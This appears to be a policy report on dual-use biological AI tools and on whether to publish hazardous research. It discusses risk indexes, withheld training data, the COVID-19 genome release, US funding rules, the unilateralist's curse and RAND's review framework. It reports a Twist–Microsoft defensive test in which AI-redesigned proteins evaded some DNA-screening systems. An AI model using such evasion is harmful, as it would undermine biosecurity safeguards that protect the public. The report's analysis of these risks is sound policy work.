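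A model can be useful without being right every time, although the objection holds for any single design and is a good reason not to treat a released model as a finished weapon. Suppose that one random change in 10,000 (an invented figure) produced the result a laboratory wanted, compared with one in 18 of a model's suggestions (roughly the success rate for the bacterial viruses). The laboratory would still have to test everything, but it could expect a success after about 18 attempts instead of 10,000. The National Academies similarly say that AI can cut laboratory testing "to a potentially manageable number" of rounds. Vaccine researchers told the committee that AI had sped up their design work, although testing large numbers of candidates remained essential.

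This benefit goes mainly to people who can run the tests. A biological model might save years for a skilled team or a government with a weapons programme, but it offers little to a beginner who cannot keep cells alive. The novice trials therefore provide almost no evidence about the risk from these models. Nobody has published a comparable trial in which experts with and without a biological model attempt the same laboratory project, so how much time a model would save on a dangerous project is a matter of judgment.

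The argument is also hard to settle by experiment. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA, told the 2025 workshop that researchers cannot produce the proteins a model has designed just to test whether they would work as weapons. Scientists can instead test a harmless ability that resembles the dangerous one, which the US government has called a "peaceful proxy". A proxy avoids the accident risk, but researchers still have to justify drawing conclusions about a virus that infects humans from success with, say, one that infects bacteria. For now that link is uncertain, so assuming that dangerous designs would fail is no more justified than assuming that they would work.

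### How many models are worrying?

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to answer this with a Global Risk Index. They found 1,131 biological AI tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 of the most advanced for close assessment. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated "Red", indicating high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case review. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

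More than 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation by a RAND Europe researcher (Zakaria, 2026). Anyone may already have copies of these tools.

The 57 tools were the most advanced ones, and the other 1,074 did not get the same assessment, so we can't conclude that a quarter of all biological AI is dangerous. If all of the others were harmless, the Red tools would make up about 1% of the total. The true share could be higher, but we can't tell from the index how much higher.

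The high proportion of open tools among those rated Red may partly reflect the scoring method. The assessment considered how mature and available a tool is as well as what it could do, so openness may have helped some tools get a Red rating. The ratings are also expert judgments about possible misuse and were not tested in a laboratory.

Outsiders cannot easily check those judgments. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalist tools it assessed. The secrecy is understandable, because a public ranking of the most misusable tools could draw malicious users to them. RAND is now building a regularly updated version of the index, with summaries for the public and detailed assessments only for trusted government users. It also plans a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own models.

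The published index figures do not include the share of tools with safeguards. A separate survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3%, or about 11, had any. The share of high-risk tools without safeguards would be a more useful figure, because a tool that predicts the shape of a plant enzyme probably doesn't need any.

Zakaria's other findings help explain why these models are hard to control. Developers in 76 countries produced the 1,131 tools, and the 57 finalists came from 24 countries, so a single government could regulate its own universities strictly without affecting most of the field. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment. Many biological tools need only modest computing power and open data, so limits on advanced chips, which might slow the largest chatbots, would have little effect on them.

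### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

Two prominent developers chose on their own to keep some viral data out of training. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for ESM3, including some from agents that the US government tightly controls, and filtered out keywords related to pathogens. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

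EvolutionaryScale first tested its model on tasks related to risk, such as predicting the structure of viral proteins, and then asked outside experts whether releasing it would make harm more likely and whether the benefits outweighed that risk. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the 2025 workshop that the experts agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones. That focus probably made the review more manageable, but a model with open weights will still be available when a hypothetical risk becomes real.

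The exclusions reduced what the models could do. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that ESM3 became noticeably worse at standard tests involving viruses. Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting how well a virus that infects humans would survive and multiply with a given genetic change. Bloomfield and colleagues take this as early evidence that data on human viruses are important for any model that could design a dangerous virus.

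The evidence has limits. The tests measured predictions on a computer, so they do not show how much harder it would be to design a working virus without the missing data. Evo 2's developers adapted ProteinGym, a set of tests other researchers had built to compare how useful models are. A low score shows that the model is bad at a particular scientific task, and one has to infer that it would also be bad at the harmful version. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach would need revising if future models could work out the missing biology from the remaining data.

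Later training can restore part of what the developers left out, so leaving it out offers less protection when anyone can download and alter the model.

The exclusions also affect people with good intentions, because a model that cannot predict how a human virus will change is less useful to vaccine teams as well as attackers. Sofroniew said that ESM3 had remained largely useful without the missing data but had less scientific value for the many researchers who use such models to study viruses or develop treatments. "This decision came with tradeoffs," he said, and the company would consider including such sequences in future models.

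## What is lost when biological knowledge is withheld?

When EvolutionaryScale left viral data out of ESM3, researchers who study viruses got a less useful model. Most decisions to withhold knowledge cause some loss of this kind. They can slow discovery, leave mistakes uncorrected and keep useful facts from people trying to stop an outbreak. The loss is greatest for information such as the genome of a virus that is already spreading, which many laboratories need at once. The loss is much harder to estimate for a design that would make a virus more dangerous, because fewer people need it and its benefits are mostly predictions.

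### The case for openness

Supporters of open science see it mainly as a way to make research more reliable and efficient. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, identify three ways it does this. People can read a result (access), check that the scientists did what they described (verification), and apply the data, code or methods to a new question (reuse). Smith and Sandbrink worry about misuse but expect that for most of biology, more openness would improve our ability to deal with biological threats.

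Biological AI is a good example of data reuse. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had put in a public archive, mostly before anyone could have used them to train such a model. According to the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025), a chapter of the workshop record, a shift towards open sharing contributed to the rapid progress of biological AI tools. It is hard to say how much, because computing power and funding grew at the same time. But the example shows that restricting data is risky for science, because whoever restricts it has to guess who will need it, and some of the most valuable users may not exist yet.

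Openness also helps scientists find errors. Other laboratories had to test the bacteria themselves before scientists learned that the supposedly new botulinum toxin was treatable. Outsiders usually need the data and code to check whether a computational result can be reproduced. Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers with poor records or invented data could claim a security concern to avoid this scrutiny. They therefore want some form of checking even when the material isn't public.

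Researchers can sometimes check a result without publishing it. Rodriguez and colleagues could challenge the common reading of the novice laboratory trial because they had access to the participants' chats and notebooks, which did not need to be public. But keeping a result secret removes the chance that someone nobody thought to consult will notice a mistake.

### The first SARS-CoV-2 genome

The strongest evidence for openness comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. On 10 January 2020, Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney announced the release of the virus's genome on a public website for virologists, on behalf of a consortium led by Yong-Zhen Zhang of Fudan University in Shanghai (Holmes, 2020, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*). Some papers date the release to 12 January, when other laboratories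 added more genomes to a database.

A genome lets laboratories start work at this stage without a sample of the virus. The standard test for a virus detects a stretch of its genetic material, so a scientist who knows the sequence can design the test. The Charité hospital in Berlin designed one this way, and the WHO put the protocol online less than 15 days after the first report of the cluster, according to *Implementation of a COVID-19 Genomic Surveillance Regional Network for Latin America*.

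Vaccine work began just as quickly. *COVID-19 Compared to Other Pandemic Diseases* reports that some scientists who analysed the genome immediately alerted vaccine producers, while others searched by computer for existing drugs that might act on the virus's proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives human cells instructions for making a viral protein, so its designers can also start from a sequence. *Mapping Data to Deep Understanding* reports that they did this within five days of the genome's publication.

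Days matter a great deal in an outbreak. For example, if cases double every five days and a test arrives two weeks late, health officials will face about seven times as many cases when they start using it (2^2.8).

Sharing continued to help after the first month. By early 2022 the GISAID database held nearly seven million SARS-CoV-2 genomes and was gaining about 800,000 a month. Researchers used them to build tools that tracked new variants, in some cases daily. Smith and Sandbrink note that medRxiv, a preprint server for medical research, had declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It made an exception for SARS-CoV-2 so that findings about new variants could reach other scientists quickly.

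The example has limits as an argument for publishing everything. The virus was already infecting people, so keeping its genome secret would have protected almost nobody. A laboratory result that makes a virus more dangerous is different, because the danger may not exist anywhere else. GISAID is not completely open either. Users must accept an access agreement, although Smith and Sandbrink point out that it does not require them to state the purpose of their research. The millions of genomes shared later are therefore evidence for fast and wide sharing, including under light controls.

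### Defenders and poorer laboratories

People who defend against a biological threat often need the same knowledge as people who might cause one, as with forecasts of how a virus could escape a vaccine.

Twist Bioscience, a DNA maker, recently worked with Microsoft to test whether AI could redesign proteins enough to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. The AI evaded some of the systems, and the partners then adapted methods from cybersecurity to assess and reduce the risk. Suppliers could not have addressed the weakness if nobody had been allowed to look for it. James Diggans of Twist told the 2025 workshop that being too vague or too cautious about what counts as a security concern can hold back work on countermeasures. The project supports letting defenders do the research more strongly than it supports publishing every detail, since the partners released their report only after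 a long review of its risks.

Fairness is another reason for openness. A scientist at a small university can download a public dataset as easily as a scientist at Harvard can. Managed access gives the material only to vetted users, so somebody has to decide whom to trust. Smith and Sandbrink observe that judging applicants by their institution's track record may conflict with fair access around the world. A new laboratory in a poor country has a short record, yet it may be the closest one to the next outbreak. Valda Vinson of *Science* and Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, raised fairness at the workshop. Vinson suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the controls.

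There is little direct evidence of how much access controls harm poorer laboratories in particular. Researchers' best-documented complaint is a general one, that dbGaP, an American database linking people's genes to their traits, makes access unnecessarily difficult. A small university could well give up on an application that a large one with specialist staff would find only tedious, but this is an inference.

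### The cost of the American funding ban

The 2026 American policy raises a more basic problem, because it mostly prevents knowledge from being produced. Vetted scientists may still be able to see a paper that an editor withholds, but if nobody does the experiment, there is nothing to share. The policy supports sharing the results of the research it allows, as CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* points out.

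Many microbiologists objected as soon as the policy came out. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said it supports robust oversight but that banning "swaths of research" would leave the country less prepared for infectious diseases. It criticized the policy's broad definitions, heavy penalties and unclear boundary between "dangerous" and "potential" gain-of-function research. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP News that the United States should make the work safe by investing in facilities and training rather than prohibit it.

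Some hospital infection-prevention specialists agreed. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that ending the funding "undermines our primary defense". The consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. But another consultant, Vangie Dennis, said the decision reduced risk while maintaining support for science.

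The policy's vagueness also troubled people who want tighter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said she thought the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious diseases.

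The most concrete evidence of loss is 40 projects that the US government suspended in 2025 and that remained on hold under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, and the government also halted some antibody research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the antibody work had no direct connection to a pathogen. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so a long delay in studying it could do harm.

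Forty projects are a tiny share of the tens of thousands that NIH funds, but that count leaves out proposals that scientists never wrote because they feared a penalty, the chill that Gronvall described. Nobody has published an estimate of that effect.

The United States Government defends the policy as ending federal funding for research with the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". In a statement quoted by VOA, the government's international broadcaster, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research is highly beneficial and that the policy would strengthen public trust.

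Both sides are mostly making predictions. In these statements, the critics did not name a vaccine or drug that depended on research the policy now bans. ASM also represents scientists whose grants are at stake. In January 2024, some of the same critics argued that a milder proposal, the NSABB's plan to extend oversight of virology, would slow research and harm pandemic preparedness (Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues, 2024). Their concern may have been justified then too, but it means the 2026 objections are not a response to this policy alone.

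The government has not shown that the benefits were small either. Its best support is *The Fauci factor*, in which Wain-Hobson argues that scientists promised the H5N1 experiments would help them stay ahead of the next pandemic, but that pandemic came from a coronavirus. He also complains that nobody compared the risks and benefits before the work began. His criticism is fair about prediction, but it does not rule out smaller benefits, such as knowing which changes to look for in wild bird flu. No clear case of one has emerged, however.

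The limits on foreign collaboration may also mean fewer working relationships between American scientists and the people likely to see an outbreak first. The policy document, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), calls global scientific collaboration "key to discovery". Yet if China is on the final list of countries of concern, federal money could not pay for work there like that of the consortium that released the first SARS-CoV-2 genome. American scientists could still use whatever such a group published.

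### Does the term "dual-use" hide the benefits?

Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025), think the debate starts from the wrong question. In their view, calling a technology dual-use encourages policymakers to compare its total risk with its total benefit, then try to prevent the worst harms while losing as little of the benefit as possible. This approach assumes the benefits will arrive unless a rule prevents them.

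Lu and Lewis reply that some benefits need active support. Companies may have too little financial incentive to develop new antibiotics or treatments for extremely rare diseases, so removing every restriction on biological AI would not necessarily produce them. They want governments to fund this work, train people in both biology and computer science, and look for uses of AI where support could bring benefits sooner. They also want the public to have a say in trade-offs between safety and progress.

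Their argument is useful to both sides of the dispute over openness. It implies that preventing misuse is only part of officials' job, and that they can't always tell from a total who gains and who loses. Two restrictions might delay the same number of projects, but one could delay cosmetics research and the other tuberculosis research. The argument also weakens any claim that publishing a model is enough to deliver its benefits, since someone still has to turn the model's output into a medicine.

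However, the article is a short opinion piece that does not measure whether the dual-use framing has led governments to invest too little. Some of its proposals also bring back the original problem. For example, Lu and Lewis praise a plan for a "Web of Biological Data", on which companies, universities and governments would share data for AI. Somebody would still have to decide which data on dangerous viruses to include and who could see them.

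### The case against openness as the default

At the 2025 workshop, the virologist Michael Imperiale questioned the assumption that science should always aim for total openness. He agreed that openness had brought great benefits. But potentially dangerous work has become cheaper and available to many more people than it was decades ago, so he thought scientists should weigh the risks and benefits again and consider more control over data and other resources. "I don't know how this kind of system would work," he said, according to the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), another chapter of the workshop record.

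Imperiale does not oppose risky research in general. Wain-Hobson describes him and his frequent co-author Arturo Casadevall as fierce supporters of gain-of-function work, and Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out* quotes their June 2026 article opposing the creation of mirror organisms. Someone can therefore support dangerous experiments and still want fewer people to see the details.

His point about cost is well supported for people with some training, because DNA synthesis and gene editing have made it easier to build and alter organisms. The point is weaker for complete beginners, few of whom finished the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial.

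The other main argument for caution is that publication is irreversible. One workshop participant called it a "fundamental asymmetry" that scientists can always reconsider a decision to withhold something, while a decision to publish openly "can never be reversed". A published fact can also become more dangerous over time. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, an August 2026 paper, still treats the 2005 publication of the complete 1918 influenza virus genome as a landmark case. Smith and Sandbrink point out that the potential for misuse of such genomes increases as the means of making viruses become more accessible. AI could have a similar effect by bringing together facts that were safe mainly because they were scattered and obscure.

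Publication is harder to reverse than a decision to withhold, but the effects of withholding may also be permanent. If Zhang's consortium had waited a month before posting the SARS-CoV-2 genome, it could still have posted it in February, but nobody could have recovered the lost month of testing and vaccine work. This difference in reversibility therefore supports delay mostly when nobody urgently needs the information.

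#### What patient records show

Imperiale's best precedent is medical data, because researchers routinely work with patient records that the public cannot see. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, for example, holds records from family doctors across Britain. It screens applicants, reviews their plans and requires that the research benefit the public. Smith and Sandbrink report that scientists who use such databases still share a lot of code, so restricting the data has not made the whole field secretive.

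The comparison shows that a science can be productive under restricted access, but not that the restrictions would stop a determined attacker. The two cases also differ in what needs protecting. Researchers can usually publish the conclusion of a medical study, such as a drug's effect on heart attacks, without revealing anyone's record. In research on a dangerous virus, the conclusion itself may be the hazard, and it may fit in one sentence.

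### Where the two sides disagree

Anthony Gitter, the Wisconsin computational biologist, took the opposite starting point at the workshop, calling for "open science by default, unless there's very, very specific needs to have controlled access". He accepted that controlled-access databases are a useful model, but thought they had limits and that developers should consider risks earlier. If the likely harm was great enough, he said, scientists might decide not to do the research. In that case Gitter's approach could lose more knowledge than Imperiale's, because restricted access lets some people learn the result.

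Both scientists accept exceptions and differ mainly over who should have to justify a decision. Under Gitter's default, anyone who wants to restrict something needs a specific reason. Imperiale's challenge would put more of that burden on the person who wants to release it.

Smith and Sandbrink try to reconcile openness with security through a rule that already applies to much research data, that it should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". They would restrict only the dangerous part of a project, which reviewers and approved scientists could still check and reuse. This would preserve much of the benefit of openness, though it would exclude some of the unexpected users who make public data so valuable. They admit that controls might obstruct science without preventing misuse.

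#### How small can the restricted part stay?

Almost nobody at the workshop wanted to restrict most of biology. Alex John London, the co-chair, thought that only a small portion of computational research raised clear concerns, and Yassif said that controls would not suppress research because most tools are not high-risk. Imperiale said that ASM's journals have a committee to examine worrying papers, and that it had asked some authors for changes but had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds.

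Supporters of openness worry less about this original list than about how it grows. The suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that a rule aimed at catastrophes can restrict much other research. Restrictions can also expand during the review of a single paper. Diggans said that when his company's report was reviewed, the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

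The list could also grow for a legitimate reason. Many workshop participants saw a serious risk in aggregation, where several harmless results can add up to a dangerous ability. If one paper shows how to get from A to B and another from B to C, a reviewer of the second should consider the whole route from A to C. This reasoning could justify restricting many papers that are harmless by themselves. A narrow system therefore needs a clear threshold and some way to release material when the danger has passed.

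#### Does defence gain more than attack?

Comparing the number of scientists working on vaccines with the much smaller number of people planning attacks does not settle whether knowledge helps defenders more. Supporters of publication often assume on this basis that it does, but an attacker may need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect whole populations.

The value of publishing a hazardous result depends on the best alternative way to share it. If vaccine teams could get the result quickly through a trusted channel, publishing it would add much less to defence, and the extra readers would include any attackers. If no such channel exists, as in the H5N1 dispute, withholding the details also keeps them from most defenders. The case for restricting access therefore depends on how well the system for granting it works.

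The answer also depends on how fast defenders can use the information. A warning about a weakness in DNA screening software can help soon, because suppliers can update the software. A weakness in human immunity takes far longer to address. Researchers designed mRNA vaccines within days of seeing the SARS-CoV-2 genome, but the general public did not start receiving them until December 2020. That delay was a reason to publish the genome immediately, because the virus was already spreading. If a new design exists only on a computer, a similar delay is a reason to wait before publishing it, since an attacker who could make it would have months before a vaccine was ready.

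## How should a hazardous result be judged before publication, and by whom?

In principle, reviewers should weigh a result's benefits against the added risk of catastrophe from publishing it. Nobody can measure that added risk, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides and whether one person alone can approve or block publication. American law leaves most of these decisions to scientists, their employers and editors.

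### Weighing a benefit against a small chance of disaster

The basic rule is to publish if the expected benefit exceeds the added probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size:

B > Δp × L

A result should be published if B is greater than Δp × L, where B is the expected benefit of publishing, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and Δp is the increase in its probability due to publication. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a result would save 100 lives through better vaccines but could also help someone cause an outbreak that kills one million people. The benefit equals the expected loss when Δp is 100 divided by 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. If publication adds a risk of 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is 20 lives and the paper should be published, but if it adds 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is 500 lives and the paper should not be.

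Both sides of the rule include only the effects of publication. If an attacker could easily find the same fact elsewhere, Δp is small even if the fact is frightening. If vaccine teams would get the result anyway, B is small too.

Editors have long used a version of this rule without numbers. *Dual dual-use research of concern* advises them to consider changing or refusing a paper when its potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society. Taken literally, this advice is too strict, because the potential harm of a pandemic outweighs the benefit of almost any single paper. Editors also have to consider how likely the harm is.

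#### Why nobody can measure the probability

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many houses. To estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 in the same way, researchers would need tens of thousands of comparable papers and a record of which ones led to an attack. No such record exists. Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which drew on articles in scientific journals but never produced an attack. The case shows that would-be attackers read journals, but not how often a paper enables an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

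Experiments cannot determine the probability either, because nobody can responsibly build a suspected weapon to see if it works. Even a perfect laboratory test would leave out the intentions and skills of unknown people, which also affect the probability.

Uncertainty about Δp tends to count against publication. Suppose a reviewer thinks the added risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, so the expected loss in the invented example is roughly 500 lives. That is five times the benefit, even though publishing has an even chance of being worth the risk. Lewis and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, and that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable.

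Reviewers can easily forget that the same reasoning applies to benefits. A paper with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a drug that saves a million lives has an expected benefit of 1,000 lives. Reviewers who count unlikely harms but not unlikely benefits will withhold too much research.

#### What reviewers can judge

Reviewers can still compare one result with another. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much a result adds to what is already widely available. If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to publish. Any piece is less hazardous while many others are missing. Reviewers should also consider whether a technique needed for the misuse will soon become much cheaper.

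The judgment also depends on who the likely attackers are. A few highly capable attackers could probably rediscover an easily found fact by themselves, so publishing it adds little risk and helps defenders. If the worry is a large number of unskilled attackers, publishing even an easily found fact may remove an obstacle that would have stopped many of them.

According to the National Academies, the NSABB also asks how soon someone could misuse the information and whether the public might misunderstand it. The second question is strange for a security review, because a paper can cause panic without helping anyone do harm.

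### When one yes is enough

Several groups often make the same discovery at about the same time, and any one of them can publish it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that this makes a harmful release likely even if every group is careful and well-meaning.

Suppose ten groups independently reach a result that would be dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. For N groups that each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

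In the model behind the formula, each group's estimate of the value of releasing the result is the true value plus a random error. The errors average zero, so the groups are not biased as a whole. But the most optimistic group determines whether the result is released, and its estimate is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single group wrongly estimates that it is positive about 16% of the time, and at least one of four groups does so about half the time.

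The 40% figure depends on the groups making independent mistakes. If they all consult the same experts, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrongful release falls towards 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the hydrogen bomb as a real example. By the late 1970s, four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny of nuclear policy.

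#### Ways to lift the curse

The groups could discuss the result before anyone publishes it. This often helps, but they may have to share the information they are worried about, and they may not know who the other groups are.

A group working alone can instead set a higher bar and publish only if the benefits look clearly larger than the risks. The more groups there are, the higher the bar should be. In one version of the model, the bar is about half a standard deviation above zero for two groups and a full standard deviation for four.

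Voting works better if the groups can organise it. With ten independent groups and the same 5% error rate, the chance that six or more wrongly vote to publish is about three in a million. A group that cannot contact the others can at least imagine how they would vote, and hold back if it expects the majority to oppose publication.

#### The record of people who went ahead

A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that history does not support this caution. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a lot of progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. But they say people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars used to be too deferential and the curse may have usefully offset this,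 whereas modern science already rewards whoever publishes first.

The objection is persuasive for unpopular ideas in general, but much less so for a result that could help cause a pandemic. Defiance has often been useful, but that record is weak evidence about the rare case in which one mistake that nobody can undo could kill millions. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* similarly argues that one well-meaning scientist is enough to release a hazard irreversibly.

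### When one no is enough

Letting any reviewer block a paper reduces the risk of publishing dangerous work but increases the risk of suppressing harmless work. If ten reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse case of the unilateralist's curse, because one person's misjudgment prevents an action instead of causing it.

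James Diggans of Twist Bioscience prepared a report with Microsoft on gaps in DNA screening. According to the National Academies, he told the 2025 workshop that reviewers' opinions varied widely, depending on how much risk each person could tolerate. Nobody had a formal veto, but the authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied, so the most cautious reviewers had the greatest influence.

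His team had started with a standard method for assessing weaknesses in computer security, which helped but missed some risks specific to biology. He wanted a shared vocabulary and agreed categories of hazard, so that people "don't talk past each other".

The wording of the question may matter as much as the choice of reviewers. ESM3's developer asked the experts who assessed it to set hypothetical risks aside, and they agreed much more easily.

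Publication is usually harder to reverse than a delay, so it makes sense to let one worried reviewer trigger a short pause and a second opinion, but require a majority to hold a paper back for longer.

### RAND's disclosure framework

The most detailed public procedure for these decisions is the one that Atanda and colleagues wrote in 2025 for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. It covers information only, so a laboratory would need other rules for organisms and equipment. It works as follows:

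1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead scientist completes Part I of the assessment, which usually takes less than half an hour. It begins by asking whether the project might discover a new kind of information hazard, create another example of a known kind, or make an existing one worse. If the answer is no, the form ends there. Otherwise the scientist describes the information, who could misuse it, how severe the harm might be and how to reduce the risk. The scientist also lists the benefits, including any that would be lost if the information stayed secret.
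2. The organisation's leaders decide whether the project can go ahead. In difficult cases they consult a review board of internal and outside experts.
3. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the team completes Part II. It has 16 questions and takes about an hour. By this stage the scientists should have a better idea of what they might find.
4. The team scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse, and the leaders use the scores to help choose a response.
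5. When the project ends, the team repeats both parts before publishing, in case the research produced a hazard that nobody expected.

Likelihood scores run from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), with labels adapted from those of American intelligence agencies. Consequence scores run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages its scores on each scale and converts the averages into what RAND calls "anchored" scores. It then looks up the pair in a five-by-five grid, which places the project in one of four risk groups.

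| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

#### A harmless example

Suppose researchers at a gardening charity discover a scent that attracts slugs from all over a garden. Growers could use it to bait traps, but someone could also use it to ruin a neighbour's lettuces.

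The team answers "maybe" to the opening question and fills in the rest of the forms. It scores the four likelihood questions 3, 4, 3 and 2, which average 3, and the four consequence questions 2, 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. If the anchored scores are also 3 and 2, the project falls in the intermediate group on the grid. The charity should then announce that the scent works but leave out the formula.

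This would be a poor decision, and a sensible manager would overrule the grid, because growers need the formula to make the traps and the worst likely outcome is that some lettuces get eaten. The grid has no score for benefits, so RAND's leaders are supposed to weigh them separately, using the scientists' written answers. Atanda and colleagues also say that the risk group is the main consideration but not the only one.

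#### Where the scores are least reliable

The grid works worst for unlikely catastrophes. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities of 0.01% and 1% fall into the same box. In the invented vaccine example, 0.01% means an expected loss of 100 lives, which is the break-even point, while 1% means an expected loss of 10,000. They recommend especially careful judgment in such cases, and possibly a direct calculation of expected value, though that again requires the probability that nobody can measure.

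Averaging can also hide a warning. Scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2, so one alarming answer almost disappears.

The framework is still useful because it makes people answer the same questions early, write down their reasons and reassess once they have results. Atanda and colleagues tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on real RAND projects, but they do not report how often different reviewers gave the same scores. Diggans's experience suggests that the scores could vary a lot. The organisation that did the research also makes the final decision, and it has an interest in publishing.

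### How journals and preprint servers review

Journals can refuse a paper for security reasons, but they rarely do. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) set up its review committee after the H5N1 dispute, and people with varied expertise discuss flagged papers. According to the National Academies, by the 2025 workshop ASM had asked for changes but had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds.

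*Nature* had a similar record some years earlier. Its editor, Philip Campbell, told the National Academies in 2016 that six recent papers had needed a technical assessment of their risks, and that the journal had rejected none of them on those grounds. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors almost always publish papers on enhanced viruses in full, typically after asking for more detail on safety and security, and often add an editorial on the scientific value of the work. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that reviewers eventually cleared all the best-known disputed manuscripts, including those on the 1918 influenza virus and on the synthesis of horsepox.

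A record with no rejections could mean that the reviewers approve everything, but it does not prove that the reviews are a formality. Editing may remove the dangerous part, and some scientists may never submit their most worrying results. Six papers is also a very small sample. A journal that rejected a third of such papers would still approve six in a row about 9% of the time.

Journals could make their review of hazardous research easier to judge by publishing how many papers they flag and what kinds of changes they request. In 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* found little public explanation of how reviewers weighed harms and benefits in practice. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* proposes that more journals publish reviewers' comments with the paper. An editor would have to check the comments first, because a reviewer's explanation of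 the danger could be more hazardous than the paper itself.

Many journals may have no procedure. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Of these, 7.7%, or about 12, had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. The survey dates from 2012 or earlier, but *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* still found written policies at only a minority of journals during the COVID-19 pandemic.

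Preprint servers review papers more lightly. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said at the workshop that bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for dangerous material and examine them more closely when the risk appears greater. He wanted more resources for this and a reliable way to know what to worry about.

#### Who has the expertise?

Imperiale thinks most reviewers do not know what the security concerns are. He said he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the NSABB. He also warned that authors can take a paper from one journal to another until one accepts it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with journals in place of research groups, because a single lenient editor is enough to get the paper published. Common standards would help, and Bostrom and colleagues think journals may have reduced the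 problem when they agreed, after the mousepox controversy, to screen papers.

Earlier review avoids some of these difficulties. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative issued guidance for research funders. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders*, it recommends a safety and security review, including information hazards, only after a proposal has shown high scientific value. Funders then spend no time on the risks of projects they would reject anyway, and they can write any precautions into the grant.

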